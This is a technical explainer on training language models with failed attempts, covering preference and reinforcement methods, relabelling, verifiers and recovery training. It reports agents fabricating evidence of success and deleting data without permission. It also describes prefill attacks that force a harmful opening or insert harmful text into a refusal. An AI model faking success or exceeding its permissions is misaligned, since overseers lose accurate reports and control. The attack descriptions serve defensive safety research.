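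A prompt that has none of these defects but is too hard for the model belongs on a separate list for a stronger model or an expert. Mahdavi and colleagues' larger model failed on 370 problems even with the strongest hints, usually because it ignored or contradicted them. Qiu and Agarwal screened their problems for errors without looking at how well any model had done. The same rule makes sense here, because a developer who treats repeated failure as proof of a bad prompt will remove the hard cases again.

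## Training on failed attempts

Hints, rewriting and stronger teachers all replace a failed attempt with a better one. A developer can also train on the failed attempt itself, because failures like the four discarded phishing emails show which wrong answer the model tends to give.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, calculated how each kind of attempt changes the scores from which a model computes its next-word probabilities. Rewarding a success raises the scores of the words in it and lowers the scores of all the alternatives, including words that would have led to a different good answer. Penalising a failure does the reverse. If π is the probability before the update, the size of the change is proportional to

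π(y) · (1 − π(y)) for the word y that the model wrote, and

π(y) · π(v) for any other word v.

Words that the model is almost certain about, such as those that grammar requires, therefore barely change when they appear in a failed answer.

The formula also shows that penalising a reply teaches the model to avoid it, but the model's existing habits determine what replaces it. If each whole reply to the phishing prompt counts as a single choice, penalising an email raises the score of a refusal 19 times as much as that of a good scene, because the model refuses 19 times as often.

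### Three ways to use the same eight attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a prompt and two of them pass. Success-only training uses those two as examples and ignores the other six.

Preference training learns from pairs of one good and one bad answer, and these attempts could form 12 such pairs. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this loss for each pair:

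−ln σ( β · [Δ(good) − Δ(bad)] ), where Δ(y) = ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Δ(y) is positive if the trained model π is more likely than the original model π₀ to give answer y. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off as the gap between Δ for the good answer and Δ for the bad answer widens. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even while the good answer becomes less likely, as long as the bad answer's probability falls faster.

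GRPO gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two successes together have the same total advantage, in absolute value, as the six failures.

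| Successes out of 8 | Success-only examples | Possible preference pairs | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | — | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | — |

A rare success gets a large boost and a rare failure gets a large penalty. The penalty is useful for safety, where a model may fail only once in eight attempts. Success-only training would keep the seven good answers and discard the failure, so the model would learn nothing from it.

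### When every attempt fails

None of the three methods gets a training signal from a prompt with no successful attempts. Preference training has no good answer to pair with a bad one, and every group advantage is zero because all the attempts receive the same reward.

Training on failures helps most with prompts that the model sometimes gets right. In the invented set of 10,000 prompts, with five attempts at each, GRPO would get a signal from the prompts with both successes and failures: 1,357 plain ones, 2,736 disguised ones and 96 hard adversarial ones. Disguised prompts would make up 65% of the prompts that contribute, compared with 31% under success-only filtering. But the 904 hard prompts that the filter removes would still contribute nothing, because all five attempts at each of them failed.

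Many reinforcement learning pipelines deliberately skip prompts on which every attempt gets the same reward, since generating attempts takes up most of the training time. Dynamic sampling generates the attempts first and then discards those groups. *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes HIVE, a method that uses less compute by predicting which prompts to skip. HIVE lowers a prompt's score each consecutive time its attempts all get the same reward, down to a floor of 0.01 so that the prompt can return if the model improves. It combines this score with the model's uncertainty in earlier answers to choose candidates, then keeps the half whose wording is hardest for the current model to predict.

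With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, HIVE used 3.9 million attempts and 86 hours of training, compared with 13.1 million attempts and 198 hours for dynamic sampling. Average accuracy on six tests was 59.7% with HIVE and 57.8% with dynamic sampling. Those averages don't reveal what happened to the prompts that HIVE rarely revisited. A developer using alignment data should log every skipped prompt, because skipping a difficult attack to save time leaves the same gap as filtering it out.

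Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, select prompts by difficulty for safety training. They drop harmful prompts that the model already handles well and sample the rest with a weight of

exp( −(d − d\*)² / 2s² )

where d is the prompt's difficulty, d\* is the target difficulty and s controls how quickly the weight falls away from the target. If the target were 0.5 and s were 0.15, a prompt with a difficulty of 0.95 would have about 1% of the weight of a prompt at the target. Sun and colleagues report that this mix of mostly moderate prompts with a few harder ones was essential for stable training.

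Other methods try to learn from groups in which every attempt fails. The simplest is to penalise every attempt. The failures-only objective of Zhu and colleagues does this by giving each failure a fixed reward of −1. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imagined success to the group before calculating the advantages. With eight real failures, the average reward becomes 1/9 and each failure gets an advantage of −0.35. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) adjusts the penalties according to the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

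These methods still don't show the model a good answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that penalties alone may push the model from one set of failures to another. Its method, NOPO, trains only on failures but multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts at the same prompt that passed. The penalties get a weight of 0.25 on the prompt with two successes in eight, and zero on a prompt with none. In the paper's tests on programming problems, this worked better than penalising all failures equally.

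A graded reward can also distinguish between failed attempts. *SAVeR²* scores safety reasoning, harmlessness, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness, so two unsafe answers can get different totals. But because advantages are relative to the group, training can reinforce an unsafe answer that scores higher than the others. If seven phishing emails score 0.1 and a slightly vaguer one scores 0.2, the vaguer email gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures would get. A developer can prevent this by never giving a positive advantage to an answer that fails the safety check. Adding hints, as *POPE* did, also avoids the problem, because some of the attempts then succeed.

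### Successes only, failures only or both

Zhu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. One version learned only from successful attempts and another only from failed ones. The table shows the share of test problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
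|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on failures alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without reducing the share of problems solved in 256 attempts. Training on successes alone reduced that share by 5.7 points, the same narrowing seen in the pass@k dispute. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

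The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without extended thinking, with its thinking turned off. Training it only by penalizing failed attempts raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with thinking on. Training it only on successes didn't improve its accuracy. The model already had the ability, so the penalties may only have had to suppress weaker habits that kept it from using that ability.

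*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison with three models and found that the result depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on successes or failures alone helped, but using both helped more. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, either alone damaged reasoning, and only the combination produced steady improvement. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out when it trained on successes alone, and eventually produced garbled text when it trained on failures alone. The paper's best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from giving successes half the weight of failures.

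*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on failures alone can work when a model is already strong in a subject, but that training on successes works better when it is weak. This fits the formula at the start of the section, since penalizing an answer mostly moves probability to other answers that were already likely. For a model strong in mathematics, these include good answers. For alignment, they usually include a refusal but may not include careful partial help.

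The reliability of the check matters too. A program that fails a correct test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain errors. On three programming benchmarks, Xu and colleagues found that between 20% and 67% of the solutions that passed the available tests were wrong. They designed NOPO for such cases. On the competition programming benchmark CodeContests, it raised the share of problems Qwen3-4B could solve within 512 attempts from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO, which rewarded every passing solution, lowered it to 48.5%.

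On the first attempt, however, GRPO did better, raising accuracy from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO raised it to only 26.9%. People who use a deployed model usually see one answer, so a large gain at 512 attempts may not help them much. It could still help a developer who needs at least one good answer to each training prompt.

NOPO also relies on rejected answers being bad, which safety classifiers don't guarantee. If a classifier rejects the novelist's scene because it mentions a bank password, success-only filtering just leaves the scene out, while a method that penalises failures trains the model to stop writing such scenes. Reading a sample of the rejected answers is therefore even more important with methods that penalise failures.

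These comparisons all measured correctness in mathematics, code or logic. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides some evidence on safety. It trained agents on tasks that limited what they could do but always had an acceptable solution. One version earned reward only for completing tasks, while the other also lost reward for breaking a limit. Under restricted permissions, the version trained with the penalty completed tasks safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% before training and 25.0% for the version trained without the penalty. The penalty clearly helped, but the version trained with it learned from both good and bad attempts, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

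### Imitating failures

The strongest case for filtering comes from experiments that use supervised fine-tuning on failed attempts. Such training makes the model more likely to produce those attempts, whereas penalising them makes it less likely to.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, on its own attempts at long programming tasks. The tasks came from chains of related code changes in real software projects. GLM-4.6 also judged each result against the human-written code, and the filter kept attempts that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

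| Training data | Average of five benchmarks | SWE-bench | SciCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 0.608 | 0.062 |
| Unfiltered attempts | 0.205 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| Filtered attempts | 0.421 | 0.618 | 0.169 |

Training on unfiltered attempts halved the average score and almost destroyed the model's ability to fix software problems on SWE-bench. Filtering prevented this, but raised the average only 0.016 above the untrained model's. That gain came from SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and without SciCode the filtered model's average is slightly lower than the untrained model's. The judge also gave written feedback for up to three rounds of revision, so some of the difference between filtered and unfiltered training may come from improving attempts rather than removing bad ones.

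A study of terminal agents, which work by typing commands, supports the opposite conclusion. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on trajectories from stronger teachers and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training data | Trajectories | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 2.5% | 3.4% |
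| Claude Opus 4.6, successes | 8,100 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, successes | 8,100 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, failures | 2,500 | 3.5% | 16.1% |

Training on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek improved the larger model about as much as training on 8,100 successful attempts by Claude, but the failures improved the smaller model by only one point. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger model's result to DeepSeek's tendency to inspect files before changing them and check the effect afterwards, which was as common in its failed attempts as in its successful ones. When they stopped training the 32B model on the inspection steps in DeepSeek's successful attempts but kept those steps visible as context, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%.

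The comparison with Claude changes the teacher, the number of trajectories and the outcome together, so it doesn't show that failures are as good as successes. Another experiment in the same study suggests that successes are better. Training on 1,700 successful DeepSeek trajectories, chosen because they contained no error messages, brought the 32B model to 19.1% and the 8B model to 7.9%. These trajectories covered different tasks from the failures, but both models scored higher than they did after training on the larger set of failures.

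The models' starting points may explain why training on failures helped here but did so much damage in *daVinci-Agency*. The untrained 32B model could hardly use a terminal, so it could still learn useful habits from a better agent's failed attempts. GLM-4.6 was already competent and was copying its own mistakes. An alignment failure also differs from an unfinished programming task, because the part that made it fail may be the only part that matters. If an agent carefully inspects a database and then deletes it without permission, imitating the whole trajectory would teach the deletion along with the good working habits.

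### Relabelling a failure as a success

A failed attempt at one task can be a good example of another. Suppose an agent must find a supplier below a certain price, compares seven, and picks one slightly above the limit. It has failed the original task, but its work would be a correct answer to a request to compare the seven suppliers. *AgentHER* automates this kind of relabelling, which resembles the methods that Eysenbach and colleagues analysed. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes four stages:

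1. A program or model classifies the failure and discards attempts with serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. It lists what the agent actually achieved.
3. A language model writes a new request that the attempt satisfies, and a different model checks the match.
4. The system saves the new request with the original attempt as a training example.

Ding collected 500 successful and 3,000 failed attempts on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks. The relabelling cost $2.98 and produced 2,144 examples. These are the success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

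| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Pairs of successes and failures at the same task | 21.0% |
| *AgentHER* | 26.5% |

Relabelling helped much more than imitating the same failures under their original requests. Some of the gain probably came from having more data, because *AgentHER* still reached a 20.4% success rate when it assigned requests at random. *AgentHER* also used a form of preference training to teach the model that an attempt fits its new request better than its old one. Without this training, the success rate was 24.0%.

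Human reviewers judged 2.9% of the accepted labels on WebArena to be wrong. The figure was 5.9% when only one model wrote and checked the requests, and 15% when the system accepted labels regardless of the models' confidence.

In alignment data, a correct label can do more harm than a wrong one, because it can train the model to do what the developer wanted to prevent. An unsafe answer to the phishing prompt fails as a response to a novelist, but it satisfies a request for a phishing email. An agent that deletes records without approval fails a request to tidy a database safely, but it satisfies a request to delete the records. *AgentHER* checks whether the attempt satisfies the new request, but not whether the model should have satisfied it.

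Relabelling is riskiest for attempts that broke a constraint, which made up 31% of the WebArena failures and were among the types that gained most from the method. *AgentHER* treats broken constraints as minor errors, which makes sense for a price limit but not for a limit on permissions. Developers should exclude any attempt that failed because it crossed a safety or permission boundary. The remaining examples need to pass the original safety check again with their new requests, because removing a condition from a request can make careful behaviour careless.

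### Using failures to train a verifier

A developer can also use failures to train a verifier, a separate model that evaluates answers. The main model never imitates the bad answers, and the verifier learns from the mistakes that model makes. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions and used it to choose among a model's attempts at new problems. In an alignment pipeline, a verifier could filter the next round of training data or screen answers before users see them.

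Without such training, a model may be a poor judge of its own work. Xu and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to find errors in their own solutions to olympiad problems. When the models reported an error, the solution was wrong at least 95% of the time. But they caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions, and about 45% of the solutions they accepted were wrong.

Training on a poor judge's preferences can make a model worse. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) took questions that a small model had answered correctly in every attempt and ranked the correct solutions by quality, since there were no failures to compare. When the model ranked its own solutions on GSM8K, its rankings tended to disagree with a stronger model's, and training on them with one method lowered its accuracy from 67.8% to 55.4%. With DPO, the stronger model's rankings raised accuracy to 75.5%.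 Rankings from a reliable judge could also help on prompts with only safe answers, for example by placing the novelist's scene above a refusal.

The failures need accurate labels. A verifier trained on labels from the success criterion can also learn the criterion's mistakes. People should label at least some of the examples, especially those on which checkers disagree.

Prompts with no successful replies cause another problem. If every reply to a certain kind of fictional request is bad, a verifier can score well in training by rejecting any reply to fiction. The verifier needs good and bad replies to the same kinds of prompt, so methods for finding good replies to difficult prompts are still necessary.

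A verifier's false passes, like those of any other check, are concentrated on hard prompts. If a verifier accepts 95% of good answers and rejects 90% of bad ones, then on the hard adversarial prompts in the 10,000-prompt example, only 16% of the answers it accepts would be good.

The developer should retest the verifier after each round of training, using new answers with human labels. Xu and colleagues point out that an imperfect check accepts more wrong answers as a model learns to satisfy it, so a verifier trained on the first round's failures may miss those in the next round.

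## Training models to recover from mistakes

Suppose an agent is asked to change a timeout in a project's test settings but edits the production settings by mistake. A good agent would notice, restore the production file, change the right one and tell the user what happened. Training on runs without mistakes gives an agent little practice at recovering like this, because in those runs it opens the right file straight away.

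The training data for the phishing prompt would have the same gap. A model that has written the first line of a usable email could still stop writing the email and continue the scene with a paraphrase. But a safety classifier would probably reject that reply because of its first line, so the training set would contain only replies that were safe from the first word.

### How mistakes compound

Imitation learning trains a model to copy demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how one mistake can put the model in situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more mistakes. Researchers in the field call this problem compounding errors.

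Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability ε at each step and never recovers. The chance that it is off track at step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, so the expected number of wrong steps over T steps is about εT²/2 when εT is small. If the agent instead has a chance r of recovering at each later step, the expected number is at most εT/r. The table uses ε = 1%.

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps, no recovery | Wrong steps, r = 20% |
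|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 4.6 |

Doubling the length of the task more than triples the number of wrong steps without recovery, but only about doubles it with recovery.

The calculation assumes that the mistake rate is the same at every step, that every wrong step is equally harmful, and that an agent without recovery training can never recover. The last assumption is the least realistic, since models often correct themselves without special training. The calculation also assumes that mistakes can be undone. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a more general result in which the T² in the error bound becomes μT, where μ is an upper limit on the harm from a single mistake. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, μ is large enough to cancel the improvement.

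The 2010 paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. The learner therefore practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that asking the expert doesn't help in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that experiments favouring methods like DAgger usually don't separate the benefit of asking the expert from the effect of the training loss. The theory therefore gives a reason to try recovery data, but can't predict how much it will help a particular model.

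### Which recoveries an outcome filter removes

Filters that keep only successful attempts still keep many examples of models recovering from mistakes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 attempts by seven models at 89 command-line tasks. Of the 610 successful attempts, 71% included at least one error that the model recovered from.

Preferring clean runs removes many examples of recovery from the training data. If each successful run has a 71% chance of containing a recovery and the developer keeps the cleanest of four, only 25% of tasks will still have an example. *Zephyrus-R1* uses a preference of this kind to break ties.

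The filter also discards the 1,184 failed attempts, which contain the mistakes that the agents couldn't overcome. Half of these attempts had gone decisively wrong by step 7, although a typical one ran for 27 steps. In 39% of them, the agent had no steps left to recover after the decisive error. But in 239 attempts, the agent had more than ten steps left to recover and didn't.

One of these failures resembles the wrong-file example. An agent building a website ran a command to enter the project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and saw its first error at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history. A useful training example would start after the failed command and show the agent checking which folder it was in.

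The failed attempts rarely show good recoveries. Only 18% of agents stopped promptly after recovery had become impossible. In another 24% of attempts, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these attempts accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed attempts, the agent fabricated evidence of success. Returning these attempts to the training set unchanged would mostly add examples of bad responses to mistakes.

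About three-quarters of both successful and failed attempts produced a visible error signal, but the agent responded to at least one such signal before it was too late in 92% of successes and only 37% of failures. Successful recovery attempts took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model on the results. They studied models from 2025, which completed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, so newer agents may fail in different ways.

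*Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), says that current datasets underrepresent failed installations, version conflicts, rollbacks and dead-end repairs. It warns that filtering for success can remove the data an agent needs to learn diagnosis, but also that failure data often has unreliable labels and can teach an agent to get stuck in repair loops.

### Why filtered corrections weren't enough

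Collecting successful corrections and training on them can fail, as an early experiment shows. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each competition mathematics problem. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its first answer might contain an error, whether or not it did.

The researchers tried two kinds of supervised training data. For the first, they kept only the conversations in which the model corrected a wrong answer, as in *STaR*. For the second, they paired wrong answers with separately generated right ones. They also tested each kind with added examples in which both answers were right. The last two columns of the table show shares of all problems.

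| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Filtered corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Filtered corrections, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
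| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training on filtered corrections made the model change more right answers to wrong ones. The filter had removed every conversation that began with a right answer, so the data had no examples of leaving a right answer alone. Adding such examples largely fixed this problem, but the model also corrected fewer mistakes. With paired answers, adding these examples stopped the model from correcting any mistakes.

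The models also practised on mistakes that differed from the ones they made after training. As training on paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own. In a coding experiment, the same kind of training raised success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

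SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, uses reinforcement learning on attempts sampled from the current model, so the mistakes stay up to date. This alone wasn't enough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns full reward on any problem it gets right. SCoRe prevents this in two stages:

1. Reward the second answer while penalising any change in how the model writes its first answer. The model can then improve only by revising.
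2. Reward both answers, with a bonus on the second equal to α × (second reward − first reward).

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

SCoRe training turned an 11.2-point drop in accuracy between the first and second answers into a 4.4-point gain, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model had fewer wrong first answers to fix, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% before training. When the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with filtered fine-tuning in the second stage of training, final accuracy fell from 64.4% to 58.4%.

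The bonus could encourage a model to make mistakes on purpose and then fix them. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. First-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so this evidently wasn't a major problem here, but a developer who rewards recovery should still track how often the model makes the initial mistake.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

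Safety training has a similar gap. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A version of Llama 2 with no safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful test requests. When the researchers started its replies with a standard refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

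The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

p(whole reply | request) = p(first token | request) × p(rest | request, first token)

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability that it begins harmfully times the probability that it continues harmfully after such a beginning. Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first probability. If an attacker then forces the reply to begin with harmful text, the model may be as likely to continue it as it was before safety training.

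Ordinary data doesn't teach a model to recover from a harmful opening, because people rarely start to write harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't help much either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

Qi and colleagues made 256 recovery examples. The model learned to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in half of the training samples, and from the start in the other half. The researchers also included harmless requests paired with the original model's answers, to preserve its usual behaviour.

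When the model was forced to begin its reply with five harmful tokens, this training reduced the rate of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of an attack that adds automatically optimised text to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. General usefulness dropped only slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. Malicious fine-tuning could still undo the protection.

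Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for why safety training is so shallow. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even a model without safety training can predict much of the rest. Supervised training pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A token with p = 0.98 gets a push of 0.02, while one with p = 0.05 gets 0.95. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the reply. The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but their measured probabilities were closer to 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than the theorem suggests.

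The same tendency to continue whatever has begun can cause trouble later in a reply. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of harmful text into the middle of a refusal, models often continued it. Their remedy, adversarial safety alignment, tries the insertion at 32 positions in a refusal for each training example. It then trains the model to refuse from the position where it is most likely to continue the harmful answer rather than restart the refusal.

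The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama 2 after three kinds of further training, all using the same safety dataset. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from the start of a reply | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 positions | 7–21% | 3–6% |

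Training on more refusals helped little unless the model also practised recovering. Recovery training helped most at the positions the model had practised, though some of the benefit carried over to other positions. There can be a trade-off between positions. When the harmful text came at the start, training Gemma 2 on insertions protected it less than training it on harmful openings.

These recovery examples all end in a refusal, and the main insertion experiments measure only attack success. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model can learn a more helpful recovery, such as dropping the phishing email and finishing the novelist's scene.

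### Adding safety judgements during pretraining

Developers can also start much earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split their pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a safety classifier's label after each one, marking it safe or unsafe. An unsafe label also includes the type of harm and is followed by a marker for the model to stop writing. The model learns to judge its own text as it writes, and to stop if the text becomes unsafe.

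The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens. They were tested before any fine-tuning, using harmful requests reworded as passages to complete. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on the ordinary model and 2.92% on the model with safety judgements. The rate was 1.01% on a third version, which also had short hints about what the next segment would say.

This early benefit disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning. The next table shows how often the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests when their replies were forced to begin with harmful text.

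| When the model trained on safety judgements | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Never | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Adding judgements during fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and pretraining on them as well cut the remaining failures by more than half. The model stayed about as useful on ordinary requests. The protection depended on the developer controlling later fine-tuning, in order to mix in some of the original data and prompt the model to begin each reply with a judgement. Without those measures, attack success after malicious fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%.

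Li and colleagues also tested whether removing unsafe text would work instead. They built an artificial medical world in which a model could learn what invented drugs do, but answering a request for a drug that causes a particular harm counted as unsafe. After they removed every example of such answers, the model could still work them out from the drugs' listed effects, and a forced opening produced an unsafe answer 30.6% of the time. Removing all mentions of harmful effects almost eliminated unsafe answers, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. With safety judgements, the forced opening produced an unsafe answer 7.6% of the time, and accuracy was 75%.

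### Do examples of mistakes teach mistakes?

An obvious objection is that a model trained to copy a mistake and its correction will learn both. This is a real risk if the training covers the whole text. For a mistake m followed by a correction c, the loss is

−ln p(m | prompt) − ln p(c | prompt, m)

Training on both a mistake and the recovery from it makes the mistake more likely. The solution is to calculate the loss only on the recovery, so that the model still reads the mistake as context but isn't trained to write it. Qi et al. and Lyu et al. both did this, calculating the loss on the refusal but not on the harmful text before it.

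Suppose the settings agent edits the wrong file in 10% of runs and repairs the damage in 20% of those, leaving a lasting error in 8% of runs. The developer builds a dataset in which 30% of the examples contain a wrong edit and its repair. An agent that copied these examples in full would edit the wrong file in 30% of runs. Even if it repaired 90% of its mistakes, it would wrongly edit the production settings three times as often as before. If training on the repairs alone leaves the mistake rate at 10%, a 90% repair rate would reduce lasting errors to 1% of runs.

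Ordinary success-only filtering already carries this risk when successful runs contain errors, because standard fine-tuning trains on the wrong steps too.

The evidence that leaving steps out of the loss works is indirect. Neither of the two refusal experiments compared training on the whole text with training on the correction alone. The terminal-agent experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer. Scores dropped when they left inspection steps out of training, which suggests that a model learns much less from steps it only reads. But those were good steps, and none of these studies ran the same test on mistakes.

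The correction can also teach bad habits. If the agent reasons that wrong edits don't matter because it can undo them later, training on the repair makes that attitude more likely. Similarly, training on a refusal that repeats the harmful instructions before rejecting them can teach the model to repeat such instructions.

A developer could build recovery data in five steps:

1. Collect mistakes from the current model, and collect new ones after each round of training.
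2. Cut each attempt soon after the mistake, while it is still possible to recover. People may need to choose the point. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a model that read the attempts as they unfolded caught at most 29% of the failures that had already become unrecoverable.
3. Have the model, a stronger model or a person write a continuation that notices the problem, repairs it and tells the user.
4. Check the continuation separately from the mistake, because a check of the whole text may reject it for what came before. Then train only on the continuation.
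5. Mix in examples where nothing has gone wrong and the right response is to carry on.

The developer should then test the model from both mistaken and correct starting points, to measure how often it recovers and how often it "repairs" work that was already right. Some mistakes can't be undone, so the training data also has to show the model avoiding them. For example, an agent that deletes customer records with no backup can only stop and report the loss, so the data should include examples of checking before deleting anything.
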